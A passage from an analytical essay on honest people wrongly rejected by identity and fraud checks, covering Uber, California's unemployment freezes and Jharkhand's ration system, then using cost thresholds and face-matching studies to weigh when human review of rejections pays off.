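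1 − 0.99⁴³ − (43 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴²) ≈ 7%.

This is not an estimate for Uber, because its human reviewers should have caught some of the software's errors. But an error rate that seems tolerable at sign-up can be far too high for a check that people face every week.

Similar cases continued into 2026, this time over documents. Moises Butron, a driver in Chicago, sent Uber an updated licence in late 2025. It lacked the middle initial printed on his old one, and Uber flagged it as fraudulent. Valorie Maloney lost access after updating her licence to her married name. Uber reinstated both after a television station passed on their documents, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Uber said its detection systems may flag drivers first, but it deactivates nobody without human review, and a human reviewer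 had made these errors.

These drivers had the kind of mismatch between documents and records that can also get a bank applicant rejected. A journalist reported on their cases, but drivers who gave up and found other work are much less likely to appear in such reports.

### California's frozen unemployment claims

In autumn 2020, California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department, began using filters to look for suspicious claims. Its director later said it had taken other states' advice and been aggressive, according to CalMatters (2023), a news organisation that covers the state's government.

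In September 2020 the agency had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards, with no plan for unfreezing those of honest claimants. That autumn CalMatters (2020) described a man whose account had lost $1,380. A fraudster had taken the same amount from him earlier in the year, and the agency had since returned it.

The larger freeze came in December, when the agency hired a consultant to examine nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the agency stopped payments on all of them without warning. Claimants had to prove their identity through a new verification service or lose their claims. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, found that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate. The people who filed them went several weeks without benefits.

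So about 55% of the flagged claims were genuine. That isn't the false rejection rate, which can only be bounded from below:

- About 8.9 million of the 10 million claims were not flagged.
- Even if every one of those was genuine, there were at most about 9.5 million genuine claims in addition to any that claimants never managed to verify.
- The agency stopped 600,000 of them, or about 6%.

The rate was higher if some of the unflagged claims were fraudulent or some of the unverified ones were genuine. A filter can therefore let through more than nine in ten honest people and still be wrong about most of the people it stops, because honest people far outnumber fraudsters.

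Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports an interim count from 18 February 2021 that gives some idea of how people responded when the agency told them to verify their identity.

| Response to the request | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
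| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The people who never opened the email are the hardest to classify. Many may have been criminals using stolen names, who had no reason to continue. Others may have been genuine claimants who missed the email or thought it was a scam. If the two counts are comparable, about 190,000 genuine claimants verified their identity only after 18 February, at least seven weeks into the freeze.

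During the pandemic, the agency also disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because it had not received documents it had requested, nearly always identity documents. Some claimants had sent the documents, but the agency had not processed them. At the time, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened post, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff.

About 200,000 of those workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of the decisions, or about 156,000. That rate can't be applied to everyone else, because people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. But if only one in ten of the 3.2 million who did not appeal was eligible, that would be another 320,000 people, about twice as many as won on appeal.

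These percentages don't apply directly to KYC checks, because the December freeze began with a fraud score rather than a failed face or document check, and pandemic benefits attracted an unusual amount of organised fraud. But a bank may also score its existing customers for risk, freeze suspicious accounts and ask their owners to verify themselves again. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that California could have given claimants 30 days to prove their identity before it cut off payments. A bank could often do the same, at least where the delay would not let a thief empty the account.

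### Biometric checks for food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest welfare programme sells heavily subsidised food through ration shops. The state of Jharkhand began requiring a member of each household to prove their identity at the shop with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, usually by fingerprint. Officials wanted to stop shopkeepers and others from diverting grain, which economists call leakage.

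In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the state's identity verification requirement with a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. They compared areas randomly chosen to get the requirement early with areas that got it later. On its own, the requirement did not reduce leakage. It made little difference to what the average household received, but households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

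The state later used the records of authenticated purchases to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the benefits that genuine households received. The evidence for this stage is somewhat weaker than the randomised part because it comes from a natural experiment, in which researchers did not control the change. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the whole series of reforms.

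The same economists also studied ration cards that Jharkhand cancelled between 2016 and 2018 because they supposedly belonged to "ghost beneficiaries", people who did not exist. Their sample survey found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Like California's 55%, this is the share of flagged cases that were wrong, not the share of all genuine households that lost a card.

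The evidence from Jharkhand applies less directly to a bank's KYC check than the evidence from California does. Households had to authenticate repeatedly, in person, at shops that might have poor connections, and many depended on the food, whereas a bank customer usually proves her identity once, with a face check on her phone. The figure of 1.5 to 2 million is also not a count of failed fingerprint matches, since people lost benefits through missing links between records and through the cuts in supplies to shops. People whose records were not already in order lost the most, and this pattern is more likely to apply to banks. A bank that measured only its average customer's experience could overlook a similar group.

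The experiment also avoids a weakness of the press cases, because researchers surveyed households whether or not they had complained. The evidence described here on bank lockouts and selfie checks includes no comparable study.

### More data, humiliation and fraud markers

Some harms remain even if the rejected person eventually gets through, such as having had to hand over more personal data. California sent its 1.1 million claimants to Thomson Reuters and ID.me, a private identity company, after they had already given the state their details when they filed their claims. People the system wrongly flags therefore have to disclose more than people it accepts, often to a company they did not choose. The 71,000 who gave up or could not verify their identity may include some who objected to this, but the count does not separate them.

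Humiliation is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is personal testimony. Manjang had to photograph himself several times a day, and Uber then accused him of letting someone else use his account. His union called the number of selfies racial harassment. He later said that to Uber, couriers "are just numbers", according to UKTN. The respondent to the Face Equality International survey described something similar when their banking app did not recognise them as human. A failed check can feel like an accusation even when the only problem is a poor image.

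A wrong rejection can also accuse the person of fraud. Uber told Maloney that she had been "deactivated for fraud", when all she had done was change her name. A firm can record such an accusation as a fraud marker, which does most damage when other firms can see it. In the UK, banks and other companies share these markers through Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, where they can last for six years. ABC7 Chicago gives no indication that Uber shared its label with anyone else. If a bank mistook a genuine passport for a forgery and shared a marker, other banks might refuse the applicant too.

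## When is it worth paying a person to review a rejection?

A review costs a few dollars and may spare a genuine applicant a much larger loss, but it may also let a fraudster in. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how likely the applicant is to be a fraudster and on how much it costs to reject a genuine applicant or accept a fraudulent one. A review that is not worth paying for when only the firm's losses are counted may be worth paying for when the applicant's are included.

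### The costs of the two errors set the threshold

Let p be the probability that an applicant is a fraudster, given everything the software has found out about her. Let C_FR be the cost of a false rejection and C_FA the cost of a false acceptance. Refusing her is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. Accepting her has an expected cost of p × C_FA. Refusal is cheaper when

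p × C_FA > (1 − p) × C_FR,

which rearranges to

p > C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA).

If a bank earns $30 from a typical customer and loses $1,000 to a typical fraudster, it does best to refuse anyone whose chance of being a fraudster is above 30 / 1,030, or about 2.9%. That includes an applicant who is 97% likely to be genuine. Charles Elkan gives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and points out that it can be rational to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

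How likely fraud must be to justify a rejection depends on what is at stake. In Elkan's illustration, an honest payment earns the bank 2% of its value, a fraudulent one costs the full amount, declining an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and stopping a fraud is worth $20. On these figures, the bank should decline a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, a bank can be more lenient about opening an account with a low spending limit.

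The rule is harder to apply than to derive. The bank has to know how often applicants with a given face-similarity score turn out to be fraudsters, because the score itself is not a probability of fraud. It also needs the costs of a false rejection and a missed fraud, which even researchers often lack. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested a system on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. In their main scenario, a false rejection cost 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, which implies a threshold of 5.4%. They derived that ratio from an earlier convention of setting the software to wrongly flag 5% of genuine applicants, and nobody had measured what those applicants lost.

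### Referring the uncertain cases

The rule above allows only two answers. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analyses a system that may also decline to decide. Engineers call this the reject option, which is confusing here because the system passes the case on rather than refusing the applicant.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simplest version, in which accepting a fraudster and rejecting a genuine user each cost 1, and referring a case to a person costs c. The system refers a case when the probability of fraud is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it refers everyone between 20% and 80%. The range narrows as c rises and disappears at 0.5, because a guess then costs no more on average than a referral.

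Identity checks need a referral rule that allows the two types of error to have different costs. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) gives each error its own cost and calculates the lower and upper thresholds for referral separately. In a test on the medical records of 768 women, some with diabetes, referral was worth using under only three of seven sets of costs. Doubling the cost of both errors made it worthwhile, and at eight times the original cost, the system referred more than half of the cases. GBG by default sends face scores between the two thresholds of 70 and 80 to a reviewer, but fixed thresholds can't suit both a bank that loses $100 to each fraudster and one that loses $10,000.

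If the bank above could buy a perfect review for $4, it should review everyone whose probability of fraud is between 0.4% and 87%. Real reviewers make mistakes, though. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that software should refer a case only if the reviewer is likely to do better on it. They call this learning to defer. In their example, a doctor is even worse than the software at recognising one type of skin cancer, so the software should make that diagnosis itself, however unsure it is.

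A reviewer also needs enough evidence to decide. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle with four possible answers in which the software gets one clue and the expert gets another. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can raise the system's expected accuracy above 50%, but combining the two clues gives the right answer every time. A reviewer may add little if they get only the dark selfie that the software has already failed, unless they can ask for new evidence such as a second document.

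*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system should refer a case to a person only when the expected loss from an error exceeds the reviewer's fee plus the harm from lengthening the queue. Fewer cases are therefore worth referring when the backlog is long. The paper's tests used language models answering mathematics and medical questions, and assumed that the expert is always right. The point about queues still applies to identity checks, but there the applicant is the one waiting, so a bank that counts only its reviewers' wages will underestimate the harm from a long queue.

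### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 100,000 applications, 2% of them from fraudsters. Its software rejects 10% of genuine applicants and 90% of fraudsters. It therefore rejects 9,800 genuine applicants and 1,800 fraudsters, so 84% of the people it rejects are genuine.

Despite that percentage, the bank should keep the rejections if its only alternative is to cancel them all. Admitting all 11,600 would earn it $294,000 from the genuine customers but lose it $1.8 million to the fraudsters.

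Now suppose the bank pays someone $4 to review each rejected case, which buys about 12 minutes at $20 an hour. The reviewers correctly approve 80% of the genuine applicants and mistakenly approve 15% of the fraudsters. Each genuine customer they recover is worth $30 to the bank, and a wrong rejection costs the applicant $60 in lost time, fees or delayed income.

| Effect of reviewing every rejection | Bank's costs and gains only | With applicants' losses included |
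|---|---|---|
| 7,840 genuine people recovered | +$235,200 | +$705,600 |
| 11,600 reviews | −$46,400 | −$46,400 |
| 270 fraudsters admitted | −$270,000 | −$270,000 |
| Total | −$81,200 | +$389,200 |

The bank loses $81,200 by reviewing rejections, so a manager who looks only at the bank's accounts will cancel the reviews. Counting the applicants' losses as well turns this into a gain of $389,200. In both calculations, fraudsters whom reviewers let through cost more than the reviewers' wages, so the result is very sensitive to how accurate real reviewers are.

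All the amounts in the table are measured against the same baseline, in which everyone the software rejected stays rejected. Elkan criticises the cost table supplied with a published loan dataset for mixing baselines, which made its figures contradict one another. A bank could make a similar mistake by counting the same $30 twice, as a loss when it rejects a customer and as a gain when it recovers her.

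The bank doesn't have to choose between reviewing everyone and reviewing no one. For a single rejected applicant, a review is worth more to the bank than it costs when

0.8 × (1 − p) × 30 > 4 + 0.15 × p × 1,000,

which is true if p is below about 11.5%. With the applicant's loss included, the 30 becomes 90 and the limit rises to about 30.6%. The average probability of fraud among the rejected is 15.5%. That lies between the two limits, which is why the columns of the table disagree.

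If the software can separate people it could not verify from those it suspects of fraud, the bank can do better. Suppose the same 11,600 cases divide like this:

| | Could not verify | Suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine people | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Fraudsters | 400 | 1,400 |
| Share who are fraudsters | 4.8% | 43.8% |
| Result of review for the bank | +$98,400 | −$179,600 |
| Result with applicants' losses included | +$482,400 | −$93,200 |

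The bank now makes money by reviewing the people it could not verify. Under these assumptions, reviewing suspected fraudsters costs more than it saves, even counting the applicants' losses. But an honest applicant labeled a fraudster may lose far more than $60, especially if other banks learn of the label. If she loses more than about $125, reviewing suspected fraudsters is worthwhile too. The bank cannot sort cases this way if its system records every kind of failure as "declined".

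### Costs that the firm does not bear

The applicant's loss from a wrongful rejection is what economists call an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on someone else. In the example, C_FR is $30 if the bank counts only its own loss and $90 if it includes the applicant's. The bank rejects applicants whose probability of fraud is above 2.9% when it uses the $30 figure, but would reject them only above 8.3% if it used the $90 figure. Ignoring the applicant's loss therefore makes the bank reject too many genuine applicants as well as review too few of them.

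Firms already lose money on wrong rejections because the customers go elsewhere, and the $30 represents that loss. If a customer were worth a little over $40, the bank would profit from reviewing every rejection, even if it ignored the applicant's interests. Some firms act on this incentive. *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a system that approves, rejects or refers each online purchase from Microsoft. A field test suggested that it could raise the company's profit by reducing both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

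But the bank's lost profit can be tiny compared with the customer's inconvenience. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) estimates what a bank loses when its software wrongly flags a card payment. It assumes that half of these payments will not go through on the card, and that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on each of those. Wrongly flagging a €100 purchase therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average. The calculation leaves out the customer's inconvenience.

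The incentive to pay for review is weakest where applicants have the most to lose. UK banks offer basic accounts, which have no fees or overdraft, to people who don't qualify for a standard one. *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cites research that people with these accounts are significantly more likely to have low incomes. It also found that some banks failed to tell applicants without standard identity documents that they could use others. A bank presumably earns little from a basic-account customer. In the worked example, if a customer is worth less than about $6, review loses the bank money even if the reviewers never admit a fraudster.

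Customers who can't leave put no commercial pressure on a company to review rejections. Bank of America had an exclusive contract for California's benefit debit cards. In autumn 2020 it stopped properly investigating cardholders' fraud reports and relied on an automated filter that froze thousands of legitimate cardholders' accounts, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's announcement *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. Cardholders spent hours on hold and could not move their benefits to another bank.

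That case also supports the reply that regulators make firms pay for the harm they cause. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million in July 2022, and a second regulator fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate cardholders, whose losses the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. A bank that expected such a bill would have kept its investigators. But the order came nearly two years after the bank switched to the filter, and it concerned a public programme in which huge numbers of people lost benefits at once.

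In the worked example, the bank starts to profit from reviewing everyone if it expects to pay more than about $10 in penalties for each genuine person whom review would have recovered. If regulators catch only one such bank in ten, the penalty must be over $100 per person. Few applicants refused a new account will complain to a regulator, so the chance of detection may be much lower than one in ten.

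Fines can also lead a bank to reject more genuine people. *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations* (2016), a student paper, models a bank deciding whether to serve riskier customers. In the model, large fines for money-laundering failures and a high chance of being fined both make these customers less attractive. In the cost rule, such fines raise C_FA. If each admitted fraudster brings an expected fine of $500, the bank's threshold falls from 2.9% to 2.0%, and it will turn away more genuine people. Whether regulation helps them depends on whether it makes wrongly rejecting them or admitting fraudsters more expensive.

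The best objection to the externality argument is that firms don't bear the full cost of fraud either. A fraudster may use a new account to collect money from victims who bank elsewhere. In 2023 the FCA suggested that the government consider whether the cost of compensating people for fraud was "being appropriately shared". In the example, if outsiders bear more than about $300 of the $1,000 loss, the bank will want to review every rejection. If instead each fraudster costs outsiders more than $1,441 on top of the bank's $1,000, review does more harm than good, even counting the applicants' losses.

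Firms provide too little review in some cases but not all. The argument that they provide too little is convincing for benefit payments and basic bank accounts, where the person may lose a lot and the firm very little. It is less convincing for a profitable account at a bank with many competitors, particularly if a fraudster could use the account to steal from other people. A firm that can sort its rejections well will also choose to review many of the easy cases without outside pressure.

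### Why wrong rejections stay invisible

A bank that admits a fraudster usually finds out eventually, because money goes missing or a victim complains. But a genuine customer who is rejected closes the app and opens an account elsewhere, and in the bank's records her rejection looks the same as a prevented fraud. Managers who adjust the software to fix the errors they can see will therefore tend to make it stricter.

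Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. Medicine has an older version, known as verification bias. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

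*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a trial of Daredevil, a check that asks mobile users to verify their payment method. Over three months, an app used it to challenge 12,474 suspicious transactions. Daredevil passed 7,612, and only 12 of these led to a chargeback (a payment that the cardholder's bank reverses). It blocked the other 4,862, but how many of those were genuine is unknown because the app did not share that data.

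The paper gives 12 out of 7,612, or 0.16%, as the false negative rate, but this is the share of passed transactions that proved fraudulent. The share of frauds that Daredevil missed depends on how many of the 4,862 it blocked were fraudulent, which the trial's results don't show. If all of them were, Daredevil missed about 0.25% of the frauds. If only 12 were, it missed half of the frauds and blocked 4,850 honest customers.

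Firms can try to find out which rejections were wrong, but each method has a drawback. *Virtual Control Group* (2022), which deals with fraud and abuse on online platforms, describes letting a random sample of suspicious users through to see what they do. This gives real outcomes but admits real criminals, and rules or product design often prevent it. For example, a bank generally can't open accounts for people it has failed to identify just to collect data. Labelling cases by hand takes labour and produces many errors, although a careful audit of a small sample is much cheaper than reviewing everyone.

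*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", a statistical shortcut in which lenders estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, for instance by extrapolating from those they accepted. This seems riskier for identity checks. If a liveness check rejects nearly everyone with facial paralysis, the bank has hardly any accepted customers like them to extrapolate from. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also notes that a measure of discrimination that covers only accepted people can miss a disparity among those who were refused.

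Even simple counts of refusals can mislead. In 2023 the FCA reported that some UK banks declined up to 35.7% of applications for basic accounts, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*. In a follow-up a year later, the FCA found that much of the difference between banks came from how they recorded cases and ordered their checks. Some banks checked for financial crime before customers reached the basic-account form, so they didn't count people who failed that check as declined applicants. Many banks also recorded large numbers of refusals under "other". The FCA said these gaps made it harder to measure the scale of any harm.

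Companies that sell identity checks publish their own figures to fill the gap. PYMNTS's *What Happens When the Customer You Rejected Was Real* (2026) covers a survey produced with the vendor Trulioo. Among firms that run their identity checks entirely in-house, 43% reported "excessive" false positives, meaning honest customers they had flagged. Trulioo sells the alternative to in-house checks, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The 43% is also a share of firms, so it doesn't measure what share of their customers they wrongly reject.

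*Solving the "false positives" problem* quotes a 2015 industry figure that 32% of shoppers stopped using a merchant altogether after a declined card payment, and another 26% bought less there. Those shoppers already had a card and a favourite shop, whereas someone refused a first account has no such established habit. Figures like these make a reasonable case for measuring the losses, but a bank should not enter them into the cost rule as if they came from its own customers.

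Review can show where the software goes wrong as well as reduce errors. Saketos and colleagues treat each referral partly as a way to gather information, because in their model the system gets feedback on its decision only when an expert checks it. Without checks, the system can become overconfident about a type of case and stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. A bank that closes its review desk saves the $4 a case but loses its best source of data on the software's mistakes. The worked example leaves out this benefit, so it somewhat understates the value of reviewing at least a few cases.

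### What more deepfake attacks do to the threshold

Deepfakes (realistic generated images or video of a person) make it easy to attempt fraud many times. If attempts become more common, the bank should be more suspicious of the same evidence, because a larger share of the people who present it are fraudsters.

Elkan gives a formula for updating the probability, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds (the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud). If fraudsters used to make up a share b of applicants and now make up b′, then

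new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose the share of fraudsters rises from 2% to 6%. Every applicant's odds of being a fraudster increase by a factor of about 3.13. An applicant who had a 1% chance of being a fraudster now has a 3.1% chance, which takes her over the bank's 2.9% threshold although nothing about her has changed. The costs are the same, so the threshold for the updated probability is still 2.9%, which is equivalent to just under 1% on the old estimates. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best decisions depend only on the ratio between one class's frequency times its cost and the other's. The extra attacks therefore have the same effect as raising the cost of each fraudster from $1,000 to about $3,130.

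A higher share of fraudsters among applicants also weakens the case for reviewing every rejection. With 6% fraudsters and the same software and reviewers, doing so would cost the bank $643,600. Even with the applicants' losses included, the net loss would be $192,400. Under the example's assumptions, reviewing every rejection is worthwhile overall only if fraudsters make up less than about 4.7% of applicants, and profitable for the bank only if they make up less than about 1.4%.

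Selective review fares better. Suppose fraud has risen in the same proportion among people the software could not verify. Reviewing them used to make the bank a profit, but now loses it about $31,000. When the applicants' losses are included, review still brings a gain of about $337,000. A wave of attacks can therefore lead a bank to stop reviewing people for whom review is still well worth having.

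Elkan's formula assumes that the number of fraudsters grows but the pattern of their scores stays the same. Better deepfakes break that assumption. If a generated face matches the stolen passport very closely, the fraudster gets a high score, and a stricter face threshold mainly turns away genuine people with old photos. The bank would do better to spend its money on checks that a deepfake can't easily pass, such as reading the signed chip in a passport or testing for video that bypasses the camera.

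A bank also needs a sound estimate of how many attacks it faces, which is hard to get because of the missing outcomes. If the bank in the example treated every rejection as an attempted fraud, it would put the attack rate at 11.6% when the true rate was 2%. Using that figure in the formula would lower the bank's threshold to less than 0.5% on the old scale. The stricter threshold would reject more genuine people, and the bank would count them as further attacks.

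## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

The worked example assumed that reviewers approve 80% of the genuine applicants whom the software rejected and 15% of the fraudsters. Real reviewers may do worse. In two experiments with difficult photographs, people correctly matched only 67% and 71% of the pairs that showed the same person. Other experiments show that people become less accurate when the software gives them a wrong answer. But wrongly rejected people need reviewers to do more than compare two photographs.

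### Spotting two people whom the software has confused

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people notice when face-matching software mistakes one person for another. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on about nine million comparisons of passport-style photographs to find pairs of different people whom each algorithm scored as alike.

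They sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would have passed. From each band they took the three highest-scoring pairs, so that reviewers faced the most convincing errors available. For each algorithm, they then added the three lowest-scoring same-person pairs that still cleared the strictest threshold. Each of 801 volunteers, untrained for the task, judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

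The volunteers recognised 67% of the same-person pairs. Their results on different-person pairs depended on the band.

| Software's false match rate | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted | Sensitivity | Bias towards "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% (calculated from the sensitivity) | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

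Sensitivity is how well someone can tell the two types of pair apart, and bias is a lean towards one answer. A reviewer who called every pair "different" would catch every impostor and turn away every genuine applicant, which is extreme bias with no sensitivity at all. The calculation uses z, the number of standard deviations that a percentage lies from 50% on a bell curve:

sensitivity = z(same-person pairs accepted) − z(different-person pairs accepted).

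For the first row, that is 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81. Someone who guesses scores zero. The volunteers did much better than that in every band, but they found it harder to tell people apart at stricter software thresholds, which remove the easy errors and leave the lookalikes.

Sensitivity also varied with the algorithm. In the strictest band, it ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across the four algorithms, although they were about equally accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues therefore recommend that buyers who plan to use reviewers consider how well people catch a particular algorithm's errors.

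The results suggest that human review helps stop impostors, but so does a stricter threshold. If a bank sets its software to NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 impostor comparisons, about nine in ten of its false matches will fall in the middle band and nearly all the rest in the strictest one. Reviewers who accept pairs at the rates in the table will let through about 11% of these false matches, or one in 87,000 impostor comparisons. With a threshold ten times stricter and no reviewers, the software would let through one in 100,000. On these good photographs, all four algorithms could run at that threshold and still miss no more than 1% of genuine matches.

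### What this means for a rejected applicant

The experiment tested false matches, so it is only indirect evidence about false rejections. The software had accepted every same-person pair the volunteers saw. A reviewer handling appeals sees the pairs the software rejected, and the volunteers judged none of those.

Human reviewers may well do worse on the cases the software gets wrong. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's and an algorithm's similarity ratings for pairs of photos of the same person. A pair that the software rates as dissimilar is therefore somewhat more likely to look dissimilar to a person. But the correlation is far from perfect, so a reviewer will still recognise some of the people the software failed to match.

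The 67% figure is also shaky because the surveys reused some pairs, so it rests on only six distinct same-person pairs. Volunteers saw three different-person pairs for every same-person pair, so they may have learned to answer "different". They also worked from sharp, evenly lit photographs, and operational images are likely to be worse. On the other hand, the same-person pairs were the hardest that the software had accepted, and someone who chose "not sure" might have recognised the applicant with a second photo.

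Even so, the figures are a useful check on the worked example, in which mediocre reviewers can still be worth paying for. If reviewers recover 67% of genuine applicants and admit 21% of fraudsters, reviewing every rejection costs the bank about $227,000 but yields an overall gain of about $167,000 once applicants' losses are counted. If they admit only 8.5% of fraudsters, the bank roughly breaks even.

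### The pull of the software's answer

Unlike the 801 volunteers, reviewers at work often see what the software has decided. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's answer over evidence against it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people, with some of the labels wrong. In all three of their experiments, people were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs.

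In a newer experiment, reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 people the answers of a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The answers improved people's overall accuracy, but when the algorithm was wrong, they did worse than they did with no help. In a later experiment, showing a similarity score alongside the answer raised accuracy by about one percentage point but did not help when the algorithm was wrong.

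Time pressure makes people rely more on the software. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the software's answer and then gave a final one. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for ten.

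It is less clear that hurried reviewers accept more of the software's errors. On pairs the software got wrong, seeing its answer cut accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The software made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

People also overrule the software when it is right. In the same experiment, their accuracy rose from 65.3% alone to 78.9% with the software's help, while the software alone scored 92.3%. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes the same pattern across five earlier experiments. Mueller and colleagues used an algorithm that made no errors on the photographs in their study and told participants it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier ones, but no participant matched its perfect score.

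These results compare people with software across all pairs, including the many easy ones, so they are not a good reason to dismiss the reviewers. A review desk gets only the cases that the software rejected or could not settle, and in the worked example 84% of the rejected applicants are genuine. Reviewers are useful there if they are right often enough on the cases the software gets wrong, even if the software is more accurate overall.

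None of these experiments gave reviewers a set of mostly mistaken rejections, so it is hard to predict how they would respond to one. Each case would arrive labelled "no match", which should push reviewers towards refusing. But a reviewer who learns that most of these people are genuine may start approving them too readily. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar shift when nine pairs in ten were matches. Participants who saw only a match or no-match answer became biased towards "match", while those who saw a similarity score shifted less.

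One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people, who saw the algorithm's answer only if they had disagreed with it. Their accuracy averaged 93.2%, just above the algorithm's 92.5%, but not reliably better than when they saw its answer from the start.

The details are less encouraging for wrongly rejected users. When the algorithm was wrong, people who decided before seeing its answer ended up wrong about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw its answer immediately. In about a quarter of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, people who decided first had independently made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to look again. When they disagreed with a wrong answer, they kept to their own view 84% of the time.

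Firms can also combine a reviewer's judgement with the software's by formula. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaged each person's independent rating with the software's score. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair. Averaging helped when the person was at most about 0.09 less accurate than the software. With software at 0.947, a person at 0.855 could still improve the result, but most people below 0.855 made it worse. A firm would therefore have to test its reviewers and leave the weakest out of the average.

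### Training, experience and natural ability

Older studies of passport officers showed that doing the job does not make people good at matching faces. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) sent students to the desks of 30 officers in Sydney, who compared each student with a valid or fraudulent photo on screen. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The valid photos were only days old, which made the task easier than it is in real work.

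Two years later, the researchers compared new photographs of the same students with the earlier photos and with their official identity documents. Officers and a separate group of untrained students together recognised 70.9% of the same-person pairs. People, like software, evidently struggle with old photographs, so a reviewer may also fail to recognise the woman with the eight-year-old licence. The officers did better than the students on official documents but took much longer to decide. The officers' years of service made no difference to their accuracy in any of the tests.

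Checking the results of a database search is harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) found that passport officers checking lists of possible matches made mistakes on about half of them and did no better than students. This matters when a firm relies on a person to confirm that an applicant resembles someone it has banned.

Short training courses don't seem to make reviewers better at comparing faces. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four courses. The two one-hour courses and the half-day course produced no improvement, though 93% of the half-day trainees believed they had improved. The three-day course produced small gains on some tests. A bank that gives its reviewers half a day of training may therefore make them more confident without reducing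 their errors.

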